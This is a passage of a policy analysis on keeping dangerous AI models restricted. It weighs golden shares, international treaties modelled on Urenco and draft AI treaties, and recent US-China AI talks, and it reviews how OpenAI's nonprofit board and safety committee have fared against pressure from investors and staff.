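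Those were reported talks, and the plan would probably need an act of Congress. Anthropic's share structure after its November listing has no class reserved for the government. The government's existing stakes are in other industries, such as the roughly 10% of the chipmaker Intel that it took in 2025. Even those may not be secure. Taylor-Kale (2026), in *Trump administration’s dealing in companies is on shaky ground*, counts about 30 such deals and welcomes a lawsuit in which Intel shareholders argue that the government had no right to demand equity in return for grants.

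A stake of this kind would do little to protect an access regime. If the government held 5% of Anthropic's Class A shares, the ones on sale to the public, it would cast about 2.5% of the general vote (0.05 × 49.9%). Even half of the Class A shares would give it only about 25%, compared with 50.1% for the founders' single share.

Equity would also give the government a reason to want restrictions loosened. If opening a restricted model to everyone raised OpenAI's value by 10%, a public fund with 5% of the company would gain about $4.3 billion, and the citizens who received its dividends might well approve. A golden share that paid nothing would not create this incentive.

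China combines a very small stake with special rights. In 2021 state-backed investors took 1% of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, along with one of the subsidiary's three board seats. State funds have since taken similar stakes in units of other technology companies. A 1% holding carries little voting power, so the influence comes from the board seat and the state behind it. The Cairo Review points out that Beijing can also influence AI companies through model registration, data rules and the allocation of computing power. The Chinese stakes are therefore weak evidence of what a share can do by itself. They also provide no evidence of how a share would fare when an election changes the government, because the same party has governed throughout.

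### A share limited to access decisions

A golden share in an AI developer could be much narrower than the one in U.S. Steel. Its central clause might list three things that the company may not do without the holder's written consent:

1. **Transfer of weights.** Sell, license, pledge or hand over the weights of a covered model, except to a cloud host that accepts the same security terms.
2. **Removal of vetting.** Offer a covered capability to users it has not vetted, or lower the published standard for vetting them.
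3. **Sale of the company.** Merge, or let a buyer acquire a majority of the votes, unless the buyer accepts the same clause for any company that will hold the weights.

The charter would need to define "covered." If the definition referred to the developer's safety framework, the board could escape the veto by changing the framework. A definition based on a test result would be harder to manipulate. For example, the clause could require the government's consent for any change that would result in the model completing more than 5% of attack requests from unvetted users on OpenAI's internal test. The company could still adjust its classifiers freely as long as the completion rate stayed below that level. Someone outside the company would have to run the test and keep it up to date.

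The second item would also apply when the owners stay the same but management opens the model to everyone, a case that the trusts and share classes at Anthropic and OpenAI handle poorly.

The clause should bar the holder from choosing the chief executive, deciding on individual applicants, demanding access for a government agency or ordering a release. Belgium's rules on giving reasons and court review would fit well. If the holder doesn't respond to a proposed transfer, the American rule is safer, because the transfer can't go ahead without consent. To keep an understaffed office from blocking a sensible sale for a year, the company could ask a court to decide if it had heard nothing after 60 days.

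Getting such a share into the charter would be harder than drafting its terms. The government had leverage over U.S. Steel because the foreign buyer needed the government's permission. An American company that buys another needs no such permission, so Congress would have to require the share or the developer would have to agree to it. At Anthropic, the board and the founders could probably agree to it now, while a later owner would have little reason to.

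### The risk of political interference

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes any government share in AI companies. It argues that a government that both regulates a company and owns shares in it escapes the normal checks on political meddling. In 2015, for example, France spent about $1.3 billion to raise its stake in the carmaker Renault from 15% to almost 20%, and used the votes to block a one-share-one-vote rule that the board wanted. At the aircraft maker Airbus, the French president and German chancellor negotiated over which country's workers would lose their jobs after delays to the A380. R Street also blames Germany's slow broadband on the state's stake in Deutsche Telekom. It considers state ownership more dangerous in AI than in these industries, because a government with influence over a model could shape what people read and believe.

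R Street calls all of these golden shares, but the three European examples are ordinary equity stakes. They are stronger evidence against the Sanders and OpenAI proposals than against a veto over three listed decisions. The government's share in U.S. Steel is a real golden share, and it supports R Street's case, because the government obtained it on national security grounds but first used it to keep work at a plant in Illinois. Even a narrow veto gives its holder something to trade. A president who must approve a merger could let the company know that he would approve it sooner if its model's answers were more favorable to him, and the charter would contain no record of that conversation.

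Supporters answer that golden shares are less of a departure than they look. According to the Harvard Law Review comment, the government can obtain one only with the company's consent, and many of U.S. Steel's terms had appeared in earlier agreements with foreign buyers. The point about consent is weak, since Nippon would have lost the deal by refusing. According to the comment, a veto is also more flexible than a fixed ban, because a company can try to persuade the holder to allow a particular decision when circumstances have changed. That flexibility is useful for a technology that changes every few months, but it also lets a careless official approve a dangerous transfer. Requiring officials to give reasons and letting courts review their decisions would reduce that risk in formal decisions, but would do little about threats made in private.

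### Owners and elections

Nippon owns all of U.S. Steel's ordinary shares, but because the U.S. government holds a golden share, Nippon still needs its consent to idle a protected plant. Any later buyer of the company would need the same consent. Few other arrangements bind a new owner so well. Insolvency is a possible exception, because a bankruptcy court trying to repay an AI company's lenders might not let the government's veto stop a sale of the company's model weights.

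An election, unlike a sale, replaces the person who holds the veto. Suppose again, for illustration, that each new president has a 20% chance of wanting to end a restriction, and that every owner of an AI company wants to open its restricted model. The first owner would end the restriction if the government had no golden share. With the share, the restriction has a 51% chance of lasting through three new presidents, however many times the company is sold.

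A new government can change what golden shares protect without abolishing them. International Business Times' *Trump's Corporate Investments Find Unexpected Fans Among Democrats* (2026) reports that some Democrats see potential in public stakes of their own, while others question how Trump negotiated his. Golden shares may well outlast this administration, but the next one could care more about jobs or prices than about who can use a model to find software flaws.

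Two changes would make the share harder for one administration to give away. The first is to require legislative approval. Belgium's government needed it before transferring its shares, and an American statute could require it before a president sold, redeemed or waived the share. This would have stopped Ridley from giving up the government's veto over Jaguar on his own, but it would not stop an official from consenting to one transfer after another.

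The second change would require consent from two holders. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president could probably remove a federal official who held the share, so the second holder would have to come from outside the federal government. A state attorney general could fill the role if Congress allowed it. If that official decided independently and was as likely as the first holder to refuse consent, the restriction's chance of survival would rise to about 88%. The company would also need both approvals for every legitimate transfer, including an urgent one to move the weights out of a failing data centre.

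## The case for a treaty

The second party whose consent is needed to lift a restriction could also be a foreign government, which an American election cannot replace. Suppose the United States and China promised each other to keep models like Mythos from unvetted users. A new president who wanted to lift the restriction would have to consider that China might open its own models to everyone, impose sanctions, or trust American promises less in other negotiations. A treaty therefore makes repeal riskier, though it cannot rule it out.

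A treaty would also do more than a federal law to weaken the excuse that rivals will not stop, because a treaty with inspections could cover Chinese developers too. One of Anthropic's remaining promises to delay depends on evidence about competitors' safety measures, which the inspectors' reports could provide.

The consequences of repeal would deter some leaders more than others. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects states to comply mainly to protect their reputations, unless the parties can switch off each other's computing hardware. In the earlier example, each new president had a 20% chance of wanting to end the restriction. If the likely reaction abroad deterred half of those presidents, the restriction would survive three successions with probability 0.9³, or 73%, compared with 51% without a treaty. Requiring a second, independent consent instead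 would give 88%, but most treaties let any party leave on its own.

### Treaties, executive agreements and declarations

Under international law, any binding written agreement between states is a treaty. American law uses the word only for agreements that the Senate has approved, and separates these from executive agreements, which the president makes alone or with authority from Congress. A political declaration is not legally binding.

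| Form | How the United States joins | How a new president can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of the senators voting must consent | Give the notice that the treaty requires |
| Executive agreement | The president signs, sometimes with approval from Congress | Give the notice that the agreement requires |
| Political declaration | Leaders or officials announce it | Ignore it |

The Senate must vote on a treaty before the United States can ratify it, meaning formally consent to be bound. This vote helps a treaty last mainly because the president must win support from both parties at the start. It gives less protection later, because the Constitution does not say who may end a treaty, and presidents have withdrawn from treaties without asking the Senate. In 2023 Congress tried to close this gap for NATO by barring the president from leaving without a two-thirds Senate vote or an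 act of Congress, but lawyers disagree about whether such a law binds a president.

### The parts that make a treaty last

A treaty binds governments, so each government needs a domestic law to make companies obey. American courts will not enforce many treaties until Congress passes a law to implement them. If a president withdrew from an AI treaty, the implementing law would normally remain in force until Congress repealed it, so a developer that released a restricted model would still be breaking the law. But the president could tell federal officials not to enforce it, as with any other statute.

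Most arms control treaties let a country leave if "extraordinary events" have "jeopardized the supreme interests" of that country. The country itself decides whether this has happened, so the clause does little to stop a determined government. The required notice period delays the exit and gives the other parties time to prepare or offer concessions.

| Treaty | Duration | Notice to leave |
|---|---|---|
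| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | At least 14 years | 2 years |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 25 years, then extended indefinitely | 3 months |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Unlimited | 3 months |
| START (nuclear arms reduction), 1991 | 15 years, renewable | 6 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Unlimited | 90 days |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | No end date | 1 year, after the first 3 years |

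None of these notice periods would keep a restriction in force for the full term of a president who opposed it. A president who gave a year's notice on taking office would be out of the treaty with three years of the term left. Two years' notice would only delay the exit until after the midterm elections, though a new Congress might by then have strengthened the domestic law.

Negotiators could omit the exit clause. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a state may not normally withdraw from a treaty that has no exit clause unless the other parties agree or the parties meant to allow withdrawal. It can also cite a fundamental change of circumstances as grounds for leaving, but only under narrow conditions. Finke thinks these conditions might be met if a country outside the treaty had a realistic chance of overtaking its members in AI. He also warns that states that see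 no lawful way out are more likely to cheat and less likely to join.

A government that wanted to keep its treaty partners satisfied could leave a restriction in law while its developers loosened their classifiers or stopped checking applicants. Inspectors could detect this by testing the models and reading a sample of approved applications. They would also protect a compliant government from false accusations, which a rival might otherwise use as a reason to leave the treaty.

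Someone must also update the rules as models change. Renegotiating a treaty takes years, so the parties can set up a standing body to vote on technical details such as test thresholds. If every change requires unanimity, one government can stop the others from tightening a threshold as well as from loosening one. The treaty could instead require unanimity only for loosening, like the four-vote rule in the example of an AI Access Commission.

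### Urenco

Urenco, a European uranium enrichment company, has worked under joint government control for more than 50 years. Its centrifuges spin uranium gas to concentrate the isotope that fuels nuclear reactors. Similar machines can make material for a bomb, so the designs could help someone build one. Power companies buy the enriched uranium without seeing the designs, much as Anthropic's customers use a model without having its weights.

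Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed on this arrangement in the Treaty of Almelo, signed in 1970. A Joint Committee, on which each government has one vote, must agree unanimously on matters that affect whether the capability spreads, such as security, safeguards against military use and the transfer of technology. The company's managers handle ordinary business, such as running the plants, negotiating prices and competing for customers.

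When a foreign company wanted to buy into the technology, its government had to accept the same rules. In 2003 the French nuclear company Areva agreed to buy half of Enrichment Technology Company, the Urenco subsidiary that designs and builds the centrifuges. Before the purchase closed in 2006, the three governments and France signed the Treaty of Cardiff (2005), which extended the controls to France and created a committee of all four governments. Areva's enrichment plant received finished centrifuges as "black boxes", which its staff could operate without access to the designs. Urenco's plant in New Mexico works in a similar way, under a separate agreement with the United States.

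A larger test began in 2013, when the British government announced that it wanted to sell its third of Urenco. The Dutch government soon made plans to sell its own third. The German power companies E.ON and RWE, which shared the rest, also wanted to sell because Germany was giving up nuclear power. Besides a buyer, the owners needed the British, Dutch and German governments to agree on how to keep control of the technology under private shareholders, some of whom might come from outside Europe. Years of talks produced no sale, and a decade later the owners still held the same shares.

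The treaties may not have been the only obstacle to a sale, since demand for enrichment had weakened after the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011. But the treaties bind the states whoever owns the shares, so a buyer would still have needed the governments' consent to move the company's technology. The British and Dutch governments both wanted the money from a sale, yet neither proposed to give up these controls.

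Urenco's worst failure came from poor security. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, went to work for a Dutch subcontractor in 1972 and gained access to secret centrifuge designs, some of which he helped to translate. He returned to Pakistan in 1975 with copied designs and the names of suppliers. Pakistan used them in its nuclear weapons programme, and Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Khan got the designs through a job at a contractor with weak security, so he didn't need to own shares or obtain the Joint Committee's consent. The group that got into Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors used a similar route.

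An AI treaty on this model could start with two allies. The United States and Britain might agree that no developer could transfer the weights of certain models, or sell itself to a foreign buyer, without both governments' consent. The developer would still choose its customers under agreed vetting rules. But Urenco's founders were friendly neighbours with a joint business to protect, so their success is weak evidence that rivals such as the United States and China could share control of anything.

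### Proposals for an AI treaty

Most proposals would limit how powerful AI becomes, and they focus less on who may use the AI that already exists. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI is a nonprofit that considers AI far smarter than humans a threat to human survival.

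The draft treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many to train, so the limit is well below what the most capable models of 2026 require. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Each country would have to empower a domestic agency to enforce a ban on research that could lead to superintelligence, and pass whatever laws the agency needed to impose penalties.

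The United States and China would start as the only members of an Executive Council, and either could veto a change to the rules. A technical body could tighten a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. As long as both governments stayed in the treaty, neither could make a lasting change to the rules without the other's agreement.

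A country could leave the treaty, but it would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, disable its large clusters of AI chips or hand control of them to the council. After it left, the other members could still sabotage its AI projects, or bomb its data centres as a last resort. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions go beyond what they found in earlier treaties. The conditions would deter a new government from withdrawing, but they would also make the treaty much harder to ratify.

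The draft treaty would leave existing models in use, and a country would get access to another's model only if the owner agreed. Scher and colleagues concede that once a model is dangerous simply to run, a treaty must control its use as well as its training, which would take more intrusive measures. Developers already restrict access to models like Mythos and GPT-6 Cyber because running them is dangerous. The draft would slow the development of more dangerous successors, but access to these two would still depend on developers and national laws.

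Finke proposes a shorter, five-year agreement between China and the NATO countries to cap the computing power used to train a model. During that time, a new organisation would work out the conditions for safely raising the cap. If the parties had not agreed on these conditions by the end of the five years, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it lapse. A party could leave on four months' notice if extraordinary events required it. Finke chose this notice period because the fastest construction of a large AI data centre so far took about four months, so members would have time to respond if an outsider began to catch up.

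Neither plan covers vetting users in much detail. Finke considers restrictions based on what a model can do, such as carrying out cyberattacks on its own at a certain level. These restrictions would resemble companies' safety frameworks and come closest to an access regime. He prefers a cap on computing power for now because nobody has defined capability levels that developers could not game.

A multinational project would go further by putting the most capable models under joint control. The Multinational AGI Consortium, which Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in 2023, would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI, and its member states would share the benefits. The members would decide together who could use a dangerous capability, so no company could change the rules and no buyer could gain control of the model by acquiring a company.

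| Proposal | Who decides on access | How a country leaves |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | Model owners and national laws | 12 months' notice, after giving up large chip clusters |
| Finke | Model owners and national laws | 4 months' notice, or when the agreement ends |
| Multinational project | The member states together | The founding treaty would have to say |

Such a project would concentrate a lot of power. Finke points out that it could become powerful relative to any single member, which is one reason governments may never create it. Its founders would also have to decide what a departing member could take. If every member held a copy of the weights, any of them could leave with the capability and ignore the common rules. Keeping the weights in one place would prevent that but give the host country an advantage in a dispute.

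OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, Chris Lehane, has suggested an international body that might include China and would be similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities. The Cairo Review argues that including China matters because Beijing will otherwise see American safety standards as a way to hold it back. Chinese leaders would have little reason to keep a promise they regarded as a trade barrier.

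### American and Chinese talks in late 2026

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI but have not negotiated a treaty. During Xi Jinping's visit to the White House in September 2026, they set up a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical announcements from both governments. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

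After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should be involved in any major military decision that uses AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) mentions no inspections or penalties to enforce the agreement. The agreement concerns military uses of AI, so it would not stop a company from selling a hacking model to anyone.

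The incident channel is more relevant to access, because one country could use it to warn the other about a stolen or misused model. But two days before the Shenzhen meeting, nobody had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Either government could stop using the channel without breaking a legal obligation.

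The United States and China look unlikely to sign a binding agreement soon. When Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Three days before they met, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in other countries. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs are likely to take up much of the discussion.

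Small agreements can still prepare the way for larger ones. The MIRI plan itself begins with joint declarations, communication channels and information exchanges, and introduces binding limits only later. The steps taken in 2026 match the start of that sequence, though governments often go no further.

### Can anyone verify compliance?

The main objection to an AI treaty is that software is much harder to inspect than an enrichment plant. IAEA inspectors can weigh the uranium that enters and leaves a plant, take samples, and seal equipment or watch it with cameras. If material is missing, the amounts won't match. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, and the copy fits on ordinary storage drives. A government might comply fully at its declared sites and run the same model for its hackers somewhere else.

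Supporters reply that inspectors can monitor the hardware. Developers need thousands of specialised chips to train a leading model, and only a few companies can make the best ones. The MIRI draft would have governments trace these chips from the factory and move large clusters into monitored facilities. Inspectors there would check whether the chips were training a new model or running an existing one. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends that even a project run by the US government alone develop tools for such monitoring, including controls built into the chips, so that the United States could join a treaty later.

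This could work for training because a cluster small enough to go unmonitored would take years to reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations. The draft lets anyone keep up to 16 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100 outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and perform at most 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, so they would need about two years at full speed to reach the limit, or about four years at a more realistic half speed. A developer could combine many small clusters, but would then need to hide more chips and the connections between them.

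Better training methods would shrink this margin. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, it would be 27 times smaller after three years, and the 16 chips could do in about 27 days what had taken two years. The draft therefore also bans research into more efficient training, although a ban on research is harder to check than one on large data centres.

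Monitoring chips does much less to restrict access to a model that already exists. The same 16 chips have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, and a model with a trillion weights takes up only 1,000 gigabytes if each weight is stored in one byte. A thief or a government with a copy could therefore run such a model on a cluster too small for inspectors to monitor, though only for a limited number of users at once.

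Some promises about access are easy to verify, however. If the treaty required public products to refuse certain requests, any party could open an account, send a standard set of requests and count the refusals, without visiting a data centre or seeing the weights. Secret use by an army, an intelligence service or a favoured company is harder to detect, and the parties would have to rely on intelligence, whistleblowers and inspections.

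The MIRI draft weakens the last of these by requiring the Executive Council to agree unanimously before inspectors can visit a suspected site, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. Each country could still rely on its own intelligence service instead, and a veto would look suspicious, but neither the intelligence nor the veto would prove a violation.

The hardware reply also depends on who makes the chips, because inspectors can trace chips more easily while a few suppliers serve the whole world. American export controls give China a reason to build a separate supply chain, which foreign inspectors would find harder to follow. AsiaOne reports that Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in chips. If he is right, there may still be time to agree on monitoring before that supply chain matures.

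## Does formal control hold when investors and staff resist it?

All five designs give someone a legal power, such as a right to dismiss directors or refuse consent. With trusts and nonprofits, the main dispute is whether the holder can use that power when the company's investors and employees oppose it.

One side thinks legal power is decisive. Whoever chooses the directors controls the chief executive, the contracts and the model weights, and can ask a court to enforce that control. Employees may resign and investors may withhold funding, but neither can lawfully take the weights. The other side thinks that power in an AI company ends up with whoever supplies the money, computing power and staff, because a developer that loses them soon has nothing worth controlling. Directors who know this will avoid fights they expect to lose, so they can lose power even if no one defies them.

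OpenAI's history provides most of the evidence, because a nonprofit has formally controlled the company throughout and has faced several serious challenges.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board had full legal control of the company. Investors could not vote on its members, and Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no seat. On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples.

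By Monday the directors were close to controlling a company with almost no staff. Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman, to OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, who had resigned in protest, and to any colleagues who wanted to follow. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. The crisis also threatened a planned sale of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Investors, too, pressed for Altman's return.

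Late on 21 November, the board agreed to reinstate Altman. Two of the directors who had dismissed him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, lost their seats when he returned, as AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, who had voted for the dismissal and then signed the employees' letter, also left the board.

No court or regulator had overruled the directors, so the episode is strong evidence that people with legal power can still yield to staff and investors. It is also worrying for an access regime, because Microsoft had a licence to OpenAI's technology and the employees could have resumed much of their work there, outside the nonprofit's control.

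Altman still could not return without the directors' agreement, however, and they used this legal power to bargain. He came back without his board seat, which he regained only in March 2024, and he accepted an outside investigation. Adam D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss him, stayed on the board.

The directors also asked employees to accept the loss of a popular leader, and perhaps of a large payout, for reasons they would not explain. A board that delayed one model and published the test results would be asking for much less. The crisis is therefore better evidence of what happens when a board dismisses a chief executive than of what happens when it restricts a product.

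### The plan to end nonprofit control

The next challenge came from inside OpenAI. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, news broke in September 2024 that Altman planned to take control away from the nonprofit board. In December OpenAI published a plan under which the nonprofit would no longer control the company, but would own shares in it and run charitable projects. OpenAI argued that it needed a conventional structure to raise enough capital, and that a successful company would leave the nonprofit better funded.

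Investors had given OpenAI financial reasons to restructure quickly. Some could ask for their money back if it did not, and in 2025 the Japanese investor SoftBank agreed to a financing of up to $40 billion that it could halve if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. This time the nonprofit's directors supported the plan to give up their own control.

Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and now ran a competitor, bid $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets in February 2025, while this plan was pending. He offered to withdraw the bid if the board abandoned the conversion. The directors unanimously refused to sell. Their refusal shows that they could turn down a great deal of money, but not that they were independent of management, which also opposed the bid. The bid put a public price on the nonprofit's assets, which made it harder for OpenAI to buy out the nonprofit cheaply.

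In May 2025, following talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would keep control after all. A coalition of former employees, lawyers and nonprofits called Not For Private Gain had urged both officials to stop the conversion. The nonprofit's own directors had been ready to give up control, but the legal power to protect the nonprofit proved effective when held by outsiders who did not depend on OpenAI for investment, shares or a job.

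In the October 2025 settlement, the nonprofit kept its power to appoint directors, and investors received ordinary shares with no limit on their profits. Under the old rules, an early investor could receive up to 100 times the original stake, and the nonprofit would get anything above that. After the settlement, employees and investors other than Microsoft owned about 47% of the company, Microsoft owned 27% and the nonprofit 26%.

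Whether the nonprofit won or lost in OpenAI's restructuring depends on what the result is compared with. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) judges the result much better than the December 2024 plan but still contrary to the charity's mission. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, Mowshowitz (2025) estimates that the nonprofit gave up hundreds of billions of dollars in future profits. He is fairly pleased with its powers over safety, which he thinks could matter more than the money if they last, but he warns that giving up financial rights tends to lead to giving up control.

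The settlement left a gap in the safety committee's control over access to OpenAI's models. Transformer reports that the settlement extended Microsoft's access through 2032, but the committee's authority covers OpenAI and the affiliates it controls, which do not include Microsoft. If the committee halted a release, its order would not by itself restrict Microsoft's use of a model it already had.

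### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk had also sued OpenAI in 2024. He argued that the $38 million he gave it in its first years created a charitable trust, which required OpenAI to use its assets for the charitable purpose he had supported. He said Altman and Brockman broke that trust and enriched themselves by turning OpenAI into a business. He asked the court to undo the for-profit structure, remove Altman from the board and award up to $150 billion to the charity. OpenAI replied that it had never promised to remain a nonprofit forever, and that Musk knew this and had sued because he could not control the company.

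After a three-week trial in Oakland, California, the nine jurors deliberated for two hours on 18 May 2026 and unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims, including one that Microsoft had assisted the breach.

Musk had three years to sue, a period that generally starts when the claimant knows, or should know, about the wrong. He filed in 2024, so he could not rely on a wrong that he should have discovered before 2021. OpenAI had set up its commercial arm and taken Microsoft's first investment in 2019. The court therefore never decided whether a charitable trust had existed or whether OpenAI had broken it. Daily Journal's *OpenAI verdict leaves bigger AI questions unresolved* (2026) describes the verdict as avoiding a potentially landmark ruling on these questions.

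Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, reports that the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult, because when the three-year time limit began is a question of fact. Appeal courts rarely overturn a factual finding backed by substantial evidence, and she thought this one was. Even if Musk won an appeal on the time limit, a court would still have to decide the charitable-trust claim.

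A donor's lawsuit is an unreliable way to enforce a company's mission. OpenAI changed over several years, so a donor who sued early would have had a weak case, while one who waited for clear proof risked missing the deadline for suing. The attorneys general were not parties to the case, and the verdict does not prevent them from enforcing the October 2025 terms.

### The safety committee's record

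The trial also produced the best evidence so far that the nonprofit uses its powers. Zico Kolter, who chairs its Safety and Security Committee, testified on 12 May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. Many other times, he said, it had asked for more data before its final review, which also caused delays. He said the company had not pushed back when the committee used its authority.

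Kolter's testimony that the committee had delayed models answers a criticism from Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen. When the settlement was announced, Weissman called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the business. But Kolter did not say which models the committee delayed, for how long or at what cost. Those details matter because a company that accepts a week's delay may still fight one that would let a rival overtake it.

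An example with invented probabilities shows how much stronger the evidence is when management resists the committee. Suppose an observer initially thinks the committee is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong committee would have an 80% chance of obtaining two delays without resistance, and a weak one 50%, because management doesn't mind short delays. Kolter's testimony then raises the probability that the committee is strong from 50% to 62% (0.8/(0.8 + 0.5)). Now suppose the committee had instead kept a major release halted for months against management's wishes. If a strong committee had a 40% chance of doing that and a weak one 5%, the probability would rise from 50% to 89%.

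Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed the settlement term by term in September. The coalition had opposed the restructuring, so it is not neutral, but it gave OpenAI credit for the terms the company had met.

| Term of the settlement | Public record |
|---|---|
| The safety committee can halt releases | Two formal delays by May 2026 |
| Two directors sit only on the nonprofit's board | Met in September 2026 |
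| The company gives the nonprofit the staff and resources it needs | No visible staff for overseeing the company as of September |
| Directors consider only the mission on safety questions | In the charter, but OpenAI has not said which questions count |
| The company reports each year on its progress towards the mission | No report by September; the first was due about the end of October |
| Leaders meet the attorneys general regularly | Nothing public about how often or what they discuss |

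The lack of staff may be the most serious weakness. The committee's members are all part-time directors, overseeing a company that trains and tests models continuously. Without their own analysts, they depend on the company's employees to tell them what might be wrong. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring, and had no chief executive in September. Not For Private Gain found that the nonprofit had hired people for grant-making and general operations, but found no sign that anyone was assigned to oversight. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that ensured safety. His testimony is hard to reconcile with a settlement that gives the nonprofit the final say on safety.

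Paul Christiano is the second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board. The OpenAI Foundation announced his appointment on 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline. He also joined the safety committee and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. Until 2021 he led research at OpenAI on making AI systems behave as intended, and he later advised CAISI, the US government's testing office. Christiano (2026), *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, puts the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He thinks the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He therefore seems unlikely to approve management's proposals automatically.

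Christiano strengthens the committee more than he changes the board. According to the website *OpenAI Report Card*, run by critics of the restructuring, two of the nonprofit's 11 directors are independent. If the nonprofit's board decides by simple majority, it needs six votes to overrule the company. Christiano and Kolter would have to persuade four of the other nine directors, who also sit on the company's board and might have approved the decision there.

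Several of those nine also have business ties to OpenAI. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, reports that David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY joined in July, ahead of a possible stock market listing in 2027. Not For Private Gain points out that both men run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras about two months after the settlement, and Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo all own shares in Cerebras. These ties give several directors reasons to want OpenAI to grow quickly, and a restriction could slow that growth, though none of this proves that a director has put private interests first.

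The attorneys general remain the nonprofit's main outside support. The nonprofit must give them 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, and California may hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to review the change. California's attorney general opened an investigation after the Hugging Face breach in July 2026. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the safety committee had known of earlier warning signs.

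Both states held elections for attorney general in November 2026. The settlement is with the attorney general's office, so a newly elected attorney general would inherit the right to enforce it. An attorney general may also decide to prioritize other cases for money and lawyers, which would not require amending the settlement.

### The argument from drift

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use "amoral drift" to describe one way a company can abandon values that most of its shareholders hold. Suppose each of a million shareholders would give up $1,000 to keep a dangerous model restricted. A bidder who plans to release the model offers each shareholder $100 more than their shares are worth. Each reasons that one small holding will not decide the outcome, and sells. The bidder wins, although every seller would have preferred the bid to fail.

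A trust or nonprofit that chooses the board blocks this route, because shareholders have no control over the board to sell. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 note in the Harvard Law Review, applies the idea to AI companies and doubts that their unusual structures are enough to stop them drifting towards profit. Investors and staff can also put pressure on the trust or nonprofit without buying any votes, as they did in 2023.

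Mowshowitz makes a similar argument about OpenAI. When control and profit belong to different people, those who want the profit keep trying to take control too. The nonprofit has to defeat every attempt, and he expects this to become "a losing battle" over a long enough period.

OpenAI's changes to its mission statement fit this account. Fortune (2026) compared the versions in the nonprofit's annual filings. In 2016 and 2017, OpenAI aimed to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its current mission omits that phrase and the word "safely". Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University, told Fortune that without an explicit reference to safety, it will be hard to hold the boards accountable for it. *OpenAI Report Card* also counts four safety teams that OpenAI dissolved in roughly two years, all while the nonprofit was formally in control. OpenAI could have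 moved their work to other teams, so the closures alone don't show that it did less safety work.

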